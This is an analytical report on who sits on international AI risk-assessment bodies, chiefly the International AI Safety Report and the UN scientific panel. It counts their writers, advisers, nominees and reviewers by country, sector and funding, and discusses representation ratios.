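# Who Sits on the Expert Bodies That Define AI Risk: Countries, Institutions and Funding

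## The bodies that assess AI risk and how their membership is counted

Since late 2023, governments have set up several international bodies to assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones are the International AI Safety Report, a United Nations scientific panel, a network of national AI safety institutes, and a series of AI summits. Each sorts possible harms into risk categories, such as loss of control, bias or labour market effects. A harm with its own category tends to get a chapter, a summary of the research and sometimes a test, and other harms can easily get none of these.

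People who want to know whose concerns get listed as AI risks often start by counting how many of a body's members come from each country and how many work for companies, and by checking who pays. How much they can learn this way depends on what the body is for and what its listed members do.

### The four kinds of body

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") reviews published research on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The 29 countries at the summit and the European Union agreed to support the work, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Full editions came out in January 2025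 and February 2026. The Report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't bind governments, so officials decide how much weight to give its list of risks.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel") has a broader mandate. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and voted 117 to two in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members for three years, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks for a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026. Governments have no vote on the text, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the findings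 do not need UN approval either.

Delegates from 195 governments review the summary for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) credits that procedure with getting climate findings into national policy, and notes that a full cycle takes five to seven years. The UN Panel produced its first text within five months of its appointment, but no government has approved its list of risks.

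AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and study how to make them safer. The UK founded the first one in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four early priorities for testing: dual-use capabilities (such as help with cybercrime or weapons), societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control. The institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for model release decisions. But unlike a literature review, its list has a practical effect, because it guides which tests the staff build first.

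Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network works mostly on methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance document, which covers how outside testers should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and log their runs.

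The AI summits bring together ministers, company executives, academics and civil society groups. They took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The declarations that governments issue there are political statements without legal force. The host may also publish its own account. At Bletchley, the UK government (2023) released summaries of the roundtables as chair of the summit and stated that they were not UK policy.

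### Who decides the wording and who comments

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite contributions from over 100 experts to the 2026 edition of the Report, whose writing team had a little over 30 members. A country's share of the larger group counts both writers and commenters, so it may differ considerably from its share of the writing team.

The table shows roughly how the work is divided, based on the rules of procedure for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and the 2026 edition's description of its process. The last row covers the summits.

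| Role | Task | Say over the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Oversees the document from start to finish | Final decision under the 2024 rules |
| Lead writer | Leads the drafting | Shares the writing team's discretion |
| Contributing writer | Drafts text | Shares the writing team's discretion |
| Government nominee | Reads drafts and advises the chair | Comments; under the 2024 rules, may have a dissent noted |
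| Senior adviser | Advises the writers and reads drafts | Comments |
| Reviewer | Reads a draft from outside the team | Comments |
| Secretariat | Organises the work and coordinates edits | None formally |
| Summit invitee | Attends and speaks | None over the Report; governments agree the declarations |

The chair has by far the most authority. The 2024 rules gave Bengio the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the text. Pouget and colleagues objected that the UK had set these rules unilaterally, but the UK government (2025) later described them as agreed by the chair and the advisory panel. The 2026 edition uses softer language, stating that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. It also leaves Bengio with ultimate responsibility and does not specify who decides if the chair and a lead writer disagree.

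Government nominees to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* have limited power over its content. Ireland's nominee thought the tone of the May 2024 interim report was "excessively negative" and had a brief dissent published, but the chair had no duty to change the tone. A notice in the UK government's pages for the Report defines the panel as nominees of the 30 nations invited to the two-day Bletchley meeting in 2023, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The UK's invitations to that meeting therefore also determined, at least initially, which governments would see drafts of the Report.

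Being listed as a reviewer is even weaker evidence of influence over a report. The UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), published before the Bletchley summit, names eight expert reviewers, including Bengio, who "only provided comments for consideration". The 2026 Report lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies as reviewers in its acknowledgements, and its writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate". A company's name there shows that it had a chance to comment, but not that its comments changed the text.

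Counts of membership can easily overlook the Report's secretariat, which is made up of staff from the UK institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advised the chair on which writers to recruit, collated the nominees' comments, coordinated the subsequent edits and advised on making the text suitable for policymakers. Condensing thirty sets of comments probably gives the secretariat some influence over which ones the chair notices, though none of these tasks amounts to a vote on content.

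The UN Panel is less hierarchical. All 40 members are authors, and they split into seven thematic working groups after ranking their preferences. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, explained the process to the General Assembly (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, an automatic transcript). Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no additional say. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. Any member could join its meetings, though those with time to attend presumably had more influence on the final text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also names three United Nations University staff who supported the drafting and answered to the Panel on substance.

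The Panel's text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The other co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". This affects how to interpret seat counts, because under a consensus rule a small group can probably delay or weaken a finding more easily than it can add a new one.

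Some people hold more than one of these roles. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Report. The two lists combined therefore contain more seats than people.

### Coding country, sector and money

Most counts sort members by country, sector or source of funding. Each of these requires a decision that can change the result.

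A member's country can be counted by nationality or by workplace, and the choice matters because so many AI researchers work abroad. The diplomats who negotiated the UN Panel tried both approaches. The June 2025 draft of the resolution allowed no more than two members of the same nationality (United Nations, 2025), and the July draft allowed no more than two with the same affiliation, meaning the same employer or institution (United Nations, 2025). Under the nationality cap alone, a single university could have supplied a dozen members of different nationalities, while the affiliation cap alone would have allowed a dozen citizens of one country who worked at different institutions.

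The final resolution caps how many members can share a nationality or an employer, but not how many can work in the same country. Forty people of forty nationalities, employed at forty American universities, would satisfy both caps, though perhaps not the separate requirement for geographical balance. The published lists are also hard to compare, because the UN Panel's report gives each member's country but not their employer, while the Report gives each writer's employer but not their nationality.

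Counting members by sector requires a choice between using each person's main post and using all of their posts. The Report lists Bengio under the Université de Montréal, LawZero (a non-profit that develops AI safety methods) and Mila. Counting only the main post would make Bengio an academic, while counting every post would also put Bengio under non-profits and make the sector shares add up to more than 100%. Two writers are listed only as "Independent", which is not a sector. Copying a body's own labels is not enough either, because the 2026 Report lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, among its civil society reviewers.

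Money can reach a body directly or through its members. The UN Panel names its direct donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund. Canada and the UK are not on that list, but Canada's International Development Research Centre reports that three of the Panel's 40 members are partners in a research programme it runs with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Counting only direct donors therefore leaves out the two countries' support for these members' work.

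An indirect count also needs a cutoff, since almost every academic has had a grant, and it needs data on members' interests. The European Commission publishes declarations of interest for each expert on the EU's AI panel. The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it requires publication only of donations to the Panel.

### The representation ratio

Once the coding is settled, the usual way to say whether a group has many or few seats is the representation ratio, the group's share of seats divided by its share of some reference population:

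$$R = \frac{s / S}{p / P}$$

Here $s$ is the number of seats the group holds, $S$ the total number of seats, $p$ the group's size within the reference population and $P$ the size of that population. A ratio of 1 means the group has its proportional share of seats, a lower ratio means it has fewer, and a higher ratio means it has more.

Nearly everything depends on the reference population. Take an invented region whose residents hold 4 of the 40 seats on a panel, or 10%.

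| Reference population | Region's share of it | Ratio | Seats needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 20% | 0.5 | 8 |
| AI researchers | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| People exposed to a given harm | 40% | 0.25 | 16 |

The same four members are half, double or a quarter of the proportional number, depending on whether seats are compared with population, number of researchers or exposure, and all three ratios are correct. Dividing by population treats every person as having an equal claim to a voice. Dividing by the number of researchers tests whether the selectors passed over qualified people, but assumes that the world's research jobs are where they ought to be. Dividing by exposure assumes that people with more at stake should have more seats.

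Nobody can calculate a ratio based on exposure without first deciding which risks belong on the list, because that decision determines who counts as exposed. If the harm is a welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments, exposure will be concentrated in the places that use such systems. If the harm is a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth equally, the exposed population is the world population, and the ratio is the same as the one in the first row.

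Population ratios for single countries are also of very little use on small panels. On a 40-seat panel, one seat is 2.5% of the total. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with around 50,000 inhabitants, has a member on the UN Panel and therefore a ratio of about 4,000, while most countries have a ratio of zero. The ratios start to be useful for large groups, such as continents or income bands.

### From presence to influence

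A ratio of 1 would not show what the members do with their seats. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished descriptive from substantive representation. Members represent people descriptively when they share a background with them, such as nationality, and substantively when they advance those people's concerns, whatever their own background. A Kenyan engineer who works only on model security represents Kenyans descriptively, but a Belgian linguist who keeps asking how models fail in Swahili may do more to represent them substantively. Pitkin was wary of relying on shared background, partly because members can hardly be held accountable for it as they can for their actions.

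Pitkin also expected a substantive representative to be responsive to the people represented, and the UN Panel is designed to prevent at least official responsiveness. Its members serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from any government. But the resolution also calls for "balanced geographic representation", and the UN presents the Panel's make-up as a way to give historically underrepresented regions a voice. The selection rules can produce geographic balance, but they can't guarantee that members will speak for their regions.

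People cite membership counts to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that people from a certain country or sector were present, and a membership list with roles is enough to establish that. A stronger claim is that somebody voiced those people's concerns, which requires records of what members said or wrote, such as minutes, drafts, review comments and dissents like Ireland's. The strongest claim is that the concerns shaped the categories. Supporting it requires some reason to think the headings would have been different with other members.

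The Report shows that people can sit on an expert body without shaping much of what it covers. Its founding statement limited it to "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day, before Bengio had appointed any writers, so their backgrounds can't explain that limit. The 2025 edition nevertheless covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio gave two reasons for this, that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower Report complements other efforts such as the UN Panel. If that is right, the four topics were dropped largely because of a division of labour between two bodies, and comparing the two editions' membership lists would do little to explain the change.

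Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the preliminary report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Without an account of how the Panel selected and ranked its topics, they say, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis comes from considered judgement or from who was on the Panel. They don't question the members' integrity. The same emphasis could appear because members study the most serious risks or because they overrate the risks they study, and readers cannot tell which from a membership list.

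## Membership lists: who wrote and reviewed the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition of the Report opens with a list of contributors, grouped by role. The list gives an employer for each writer and senior adviser, and names the civil society and industry reviewers as organisations. Each role can therefore be counted separately, which matters because the writers control the text and everyone else can only comment on it.

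The counts below list each person under the country where their listed institution has its headquarters. "North America" means the United States and Canada. Mexico is counted under Latin America and Türkiye under Asia. The counts exclude the chair.

### Where the writers and advisers work

The International AI Safety Report lists 33 writers: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. It also lists 24 senior advisers. The third column of the table shows which countries nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, through which governments comment on drafts.

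| Location | Writers | Senior advisers | National nominees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of Asia | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Latin America | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Oceania | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent or not placed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 24 | 29 |

Two thirds of the writers work at American or British institutions. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng, is employed outside Europe and North America, at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Four of the senior advisers are also employed outside those regions: Teresa Ludermir in Brazil, Alvaro Soto in Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nobody in either group is listed at an institution in Africa or in any Asian country except China.

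The nominees are more geographically diverse than the writers and senior advisers, and 19 of their 29 countries are outside Europe and North America. About 86% of the world's population lives outside those two regions, so the representation ratio is roughly 0.8 for the nominees, 0.2 for the senior advisers and 0.04 for the writers. All three ratios would be higher if measured against the world's AI researchers instead. Nearly all of the Report's geographic breadth is therefore among the people who advise on it.

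Even among the nominees, only nine of 29 are from countries clearly in the Global South: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The 19 also include nominees from Japan, Singapore, Israel, Australia and several other rich countries. Some definitions of the Global South exclude China, which leaves eight nominees and no writers.

The three unplaced writers could change the ranking at the top of the table, though not the overall picture. Raymond Douglas's employer, Telic Research, is hard to assign to a country, and Girish Sastry and Stephen Clare are listed as "Independent". But Clare, one of the two lead writers, has a staff profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank, which says he oversees research processes and programs. He may have joined after the writing ended. Counting him under the UK would give it 12 writers,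 more than the United States.

### Universities, think tanks and companies

Sorting the same 57 people by type of employer gives the following result.

| Type of employer | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 14 | 17 |
| Research institutes and programmes | 4 | 4 |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 11 | 3 |
| Government agencies | 1 | 0 |
| Companies | 0 | 0 |
| Independent or unclear | 3 | 0 |

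The International AI Safety Report lists none of its writers or senior advisers as working at a frontier AI company. The only government employee among the writers is Nicole Wheeler of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funding body.

A noticeably smaller share of the writers than of the senior advisers are academics. A third of the writers come from think tanks and other non-profits, several of which work mainly on the risks of advanced AI, such as SaferAI in France, and Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. A think tank founded to study one kind of risk tends to hire people who already take that risk seriously, while a university department usually employs people with more varied interests. This difference may be the best reason to look at sectors, although specializing in these risks also makes the think-tank writers well qualified.

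The non-profit row involves some judgement. Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise, and Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, so a stricter coder might move both to the company row. Listed affiliations also change quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update from November 2025, lists Sören Mindermann as "Independent". The 2026 edition, which Mindermann helped plan, came out three months later and gives the affiliation as Mila.

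Most of the Report's famous contributors are senior advisers, who commented on text that other people drafted. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, and Daron Acemoglu, who has a Nobel prize in economics. The writing team includes doctoral students. Readers who judge the Report by its best-known contributors will probably overestimate how much those people wrote.

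### What the government nominees do

When the British government introduced the panel in February 2024, it said experts from 30 leading AI nations, the EU and the UN would "drive forward the first edition" (UK government, *Global experts to contribute to international AI Safety Report*). The 2026 edition describes a smaller role, in which the panel "provided technical feedback only".

The panel may have had slightly more influence than that description suggests. In the interim version of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full draft. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) also lists shaping the scope among the panel's tasks for the 2026 edition. The nominees could only try to persuade the chair, who had the final decision on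 scope under the 2024 rules. But suggesting which risks to include at the planning stage can have a larger effect than commenting on a finished chapter, so if the nominees influenced the Report's risk categories, they most likely did so during planning.

At least 16 of the 28 nominees on the list the UK government published in July 2025 worked for ministries, state agencies or official advisory councils. Two of the 30 countries had yet to name anyone. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Switzerland an official from its economics department, and Türkiye a ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations. Only five nominees were academics, counting South Korea's Kyoung Mu Lee, whose listed job title appears to be a mistake. It repeats, almost word for word, the title given for Nigeria's nominee, whereas the report's 2025 edition lists Lee as a professor at Seoul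 National University.

Two nominees worked for companies. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel. Neither company is a frontier AI developer. Governments can therefore bring industry onto the panel, even though the writing team has no company employees.

Countries may replace their nominees between editions. Australia was one of the two countries without a nominee in July 2025, but Liming Zhu of the national science agency represented it for the 2026 edition, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

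However, the set of countries has hardly changed. Under the 2024 rules, the UK government was to have membership re-evaluated after every AI summit. Summits followed in Seoul and Paris, but every country the 2026 edition lists was already on the interim version's panel. The OECD joined, and one country left.

### The absence of the United States

The country that left was the United States. Its nominee to the 2025 edition was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the July 2025 list has Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The interim update of November 2025 still gives the number of nominating countries as 30. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026, gives it as 29 and doesn't name the United States. The United States therefore probably left in the last few months before publication.

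Bengio confirmed at the time that the American government had declined to back the final Report. It had commented on earlier versions. Its reasons are not public, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. The government may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of its wider withdrawal from international arrangements that winter, including the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

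The United States' withdrawal probably hurt the Report's political support more than its substance, because nominees can only comment and the United States had already done so. Americans remained on the project, and a third of the writers and almost half of the senior advisers work in the United States. This is perhaps the clearest case of a country's official seat having little to do with its researchers' participation, since a count of nominees alone would suggest that the United States played no part in the 2026 edition.

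### The reviewers

Outside organisations have become a much larger part of the process since it began. For the interim version in May 2024, Bengio intentionally excluded private companies to avoid conflicts of interest and took input from a very small set of civil society groups. The organisations that the interim version thanks for comments were all based in the UK. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the project as having a "limited set of stakeholders", which was fair at that point. Bengio had by then already invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full edition. The 2025 edition lists 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies as reviewers, and the 2026 edition lists 30 and 18. (The second list has a stray comma in the name of an Israeli law centre, so an automatic count gives 31 and 18.)

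Five large developers of general-purpose models reviewed the 2026 edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI did not review the previous edition. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company to review the 2025 edition, is not on the 2026 list. No other major Chinese developer replaced it, although the best open-weight models are Chinese.

African and Asian organisations appear here in larger numbers than among the writers or senior advisers.

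| Region | Civil society reviewers, 2026 | Industry reviewers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | African Centre for Technology Studies (Kenya), Center for Law and Innovation at the Certa Foundation (Rwanda), Equiano Institute | Digital Umuganda (Rwanda), Qhala (Kenya) |
| South and East Asia | AI Safety Asia, Digital Futures Lab (India), NASSCOM (India) | LG AI Research (South Korea), Naver (South Korea) |
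| Western Asia | Israel Democracy Institute, Meir Shamgar center for digital law (Israel), Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Policies Association | G42 (United Arab Emirates) |

At least 19 of the 48 reviewing organisations, or about 40%, are from outside Europe and North America, including at least five from Australia and New Zealand. The share is 3% for writers, 17% for senior advisers and 66% for national nominees. It is higher in roles with less say over the wording, though nominees and reviewers have similar formal power.

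Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the report are not really outsiders, because each also employs one of its writers: SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Jane Munga, one of the report's senior advisers, is also at Carnegie. Colleagues can be demanding critics, and someone other than the writer may have done the reviewing. But no African organisation on the list had anyone on the writing team.

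The 2026 edition also lists 71 informal reviewers by name, without their employers. Counting them by country or sector would require looking up each person. The figures above exclude them, and so could understate how many company employees read drafts.

In its announcement of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government said there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also praised the valuable input of industry leaders and said the chair and writers had considered all feedback and included it where needed. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means something like control. Companies could not require changes, but some of their comments may well have led to changes.

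### Changes between the two editions

The 2025 edition, published by the UK government, has 30 writers and 32 senior advisers. Two of the advisers, Olubayo Adekanmbi and Pascale Fung, had moved to EqualyzAI and Meta respectively by then. They contributed before moving, so the table counts them at the employers named in the interim version, Data Science Nigeria and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

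| Location of employer | Writers, 2025 | Writers, 2026 | Advisers, 2025 | Advisers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Canada and rest of Europe | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Independent or not placed | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 33 | 32 | 24 |

The main change among the writers is a shift from American to British institutions. The number at British institutions more than doubled, and the American share fell from over half to a third. Most of the new writers were in place by late 2025, before the American government withdrew, and nothing suggests that the shift and the withdrawal are connected.

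The number of writers and senior advisers from outside Europe and North America fell from 9 out of 62 in the 2025 edition to 5 out of 57 in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition had a writer and a senior adviser from Hong Kong, a senior adviser from Nigeria and another from South Korea, and the 2026 edition has none of them. With numbers this low, a few people being too busy could explain the whole decline, so it would be unwise to infer a policy from it. Over the same period, the number of African organisations among the reviewers rose from two, the Certa Foundation and the South African company Lelapa AI, to five.

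The number of writers from universities also fell, from 17 of 30 to 14 of 33, while the number from non-profits and think tanks rose from nine to eleven. Part of the fall in university writers is only a change of affiliation, since Wheeler was at the University of Birmingham in 2025 and is now at a government agency.

Turnover among the writers was larger than any of these shifts, as only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had written for the previous edition. Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the 2025 writing under Bengio, advised the chair during the planning phase from February to July 2025 and then became consultants to the team. They are in neither column of the tables, even though planning is when a contributor could most easily affect which risks the Report covers. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope, and its contributor list doesn't show how much the two influenced that change.

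The rise in the headline total also doesn't show that more experts took part in the same roles. Bengio's foreword to the 2025 edition mentions 96 experts, which is the sum of the chair, the writers, the senior advisers and the 33 nominees. The 2026 edition mentions "over 100", but the same groups add up to 90, or 92 with the two advisers to the chair. The larger figure must include other people, perhaps some reviewers or members of the secretariat.

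### Nationality, authorship and comments

These counts are by institution, and a count by nationality would look more diverse. Munga works on African technology policy but appears in the American row because Carnegie is based in Washington. Acemoglu, who was born in Istanbul, is in the same row. However, guessing nationalities from names would be unreliable and somewhat disrespectful, and the result might not be more useful. Someone who grew up in Lagos and has worked at Stanford for twenty years brings knowledge of both places, which neither count would reflect.

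The list also doesn't show who wrote what. The 33 writers surely didn't contribute equally, but the only evidence of who did what comes from other sources. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed two of the writers, and its *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) says that Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the section on technical safeguards. The interim updates offer weaker clues. Casper and Jessica Newman are not listed as writers of the October 2025 update on capabilities and risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*), but both are listed for the November update on safeguards. Without a list of writers for each section, one can only compare whole teams, and can't check whether, say, the writers on loss of control came from different institutions than the writers on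 labour markets.

There is even less public information about comments. The 2024 rules do not require anyone to publish what nominees or reviewers wrote, or how the writers responded. They require only that nominees who still object to a near-final draft have the option of a footnote or an appendix entry. The interim version had such an appendix, "Differing views", and both entries came from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. Besides objecting to the tone, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission".

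This is the only case in which a nominee's view on what the Report should cover is public. Neither of the later editions has a heading for human rights in its table of contents, although both could discuss rights under other headings. Both have a section on manipulation, which overlaps with the concern about democratic processes. Neither has an appendix of differing views, which could mean that the other nominees agreed with the text, settled their disagreements privately, or did not think a footnote was worthwhile. If an official from Kenya or Indonesia had asked for a new risk category and been refused, the published record would not show it.

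## Membership lists: the UN scientific panel by nationality and by workplace

*Panel Members*, the United Nations' web page of short biographies, gives a country for each of the UN Panel's 40 members and usually an employer. The Panel's members, unlike the Report's, can therefore be counted by nationality as well as by workplace. The two counts differ most for Africa. Africans hold a share of seats close to Africa's share of the world's population, but about half as many members work in Africa.

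### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates had to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for applications in English, which may have put off some good candidates in French-speaking Africa or Latin America. Even so, the UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat.

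UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people. Under the founding resolution, he had to consider expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The resolution set no weights for these criteria.

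The 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows. Two universities also reached the limit of two members per employer. Adji Bousso Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova work at Princeton, and Mennatallah El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf are professors at ETH Zurich.

The UN's account of the selection gives the total number of applications but no breakdown by country. A breakdown would help explain gaps in the Panel's membership, such as the absence of anyone from Central Asia. If 10 of the 2,600 applicants were Central Asian, the likely reason would be that few people there applied, but if 200 were, the selectors' preferences would be a better explanation.

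The bodies that reviewed the candidates also support the Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

### The recorded vote

Guterres announced the list on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted on it eight days later. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

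The American representative called the Panel and the associated Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. None of her reasons in the summary concerns the people on the list. As with the Report, researchers at American institutions took part without the American government's support.

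Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative saw a potential conflict of interest in Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including what the summary describes as "managing a leading State-owned bank". This somewhat overstates the job, since Neznamov's biography gives the title of managing director for human-centric AI at the bank, Sberbank. However, Neznamov also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

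The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a government that objected to one person could only vote against the whole list, abstain or complain. The tally is therefore very weak evidence of what governments thought of individual members or the geographical balance. Mexico's representative praised the balance and regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the list as a whole.

Another 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece by a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency, reports that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. That is possible, but small countries have small missions in New York that can't attend everything. Some may have lost their vote, because the UN suspends the voting rights of countries that fall two years behind on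 their dues. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had just paid enough to get below that threshold.

### Where the 40 members work

The UN divides its member states into five regional groups for elections. The Western European and Others group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and, for elections, Türkiye. The table counts the Panel's members in each group twice, first by the country the UN lists for them and then by where they hold their main post. Population shares are approximate.

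| UN regional group | Members by nationality | Members by workplace | Share of world population | Ratio by nationality | Ratio by workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 4 | 19% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 9 | 57.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 2 | 4% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 8% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Western European and Others | 15 | 22 | 11.5% | 3.3 | 4.8 |
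| Total | 40 | 40 | 100% | | |

Seven members move into the Western group when counted by workplace instead of nationality, and no members move into any other group. Four of the seven are African. Dieng, who is Senegalese, works at Princeton, and El-Assady, who is Egyptian, works at ETH Zurich. Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is at the University of Luxembourg. The other three are Hoda Heidari of Iran, Korolova of Latvia and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, who all work at American universities.

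The United States has two members by nationality, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and at least seven by workplace. The workplace count adds Dieng, Heidari, Korolova, Ottley and the Italian computer scientist Silvio Savarese. Counting by workplace raises the country's representation ratio from about 1.2 to 4.2.

The workplace column is partly guesswork. The biographies don't state where six of the members mainly work, and the table assumes that all six work in their home regions:

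- Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde) runs a company called CoastGIS.
- Bilal Mateen (Pakistan) is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health non-profit.
- Maximilian Nickel (Germany) is a research director at Meta.
- Carlos Coello Coello (Mexico) and Haitao Song (China) have no employer in their biographies.
- Maria Ressa (Philippines) co-founded the news site Rappler in Manila and is also a professor at Columbia University in New York.

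Two others, Schölkopf and Johanna Pirker, each have ties to institutions in two countries, all in the Western group. Bissyandé, who also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, is harder to place than the table suggests. If that post is considered the more important one, the count for Africa is five members.

An independent recount by Kherroubi Garcia (2026) in *Tech Futures* found a larger shift. It used public information about each member and placed nine in the United States, four in the UK and only three in Africa. These totals fit the biographies if Ressa, Nickel, Mateen and Dramé all work in the United States or the UK. The Western group would then have 25 of the 40 seats, and Africa's ratio would fall to 0.4.

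Asia-Pacific has the lowest ratio by nationality, and emigration explains little of this. India and China each have over a sixth of the world's population, so proportional representation would give each about seven seats. The resolution allows each at most two, and India has one. A limit per nationality spreads seats over many countries, which helps small ones but gives people in very large countries fewer seats per head. Whether that is unfair depends on whether countries or people should be treated as equal, and the UN usually treats countries as equal.

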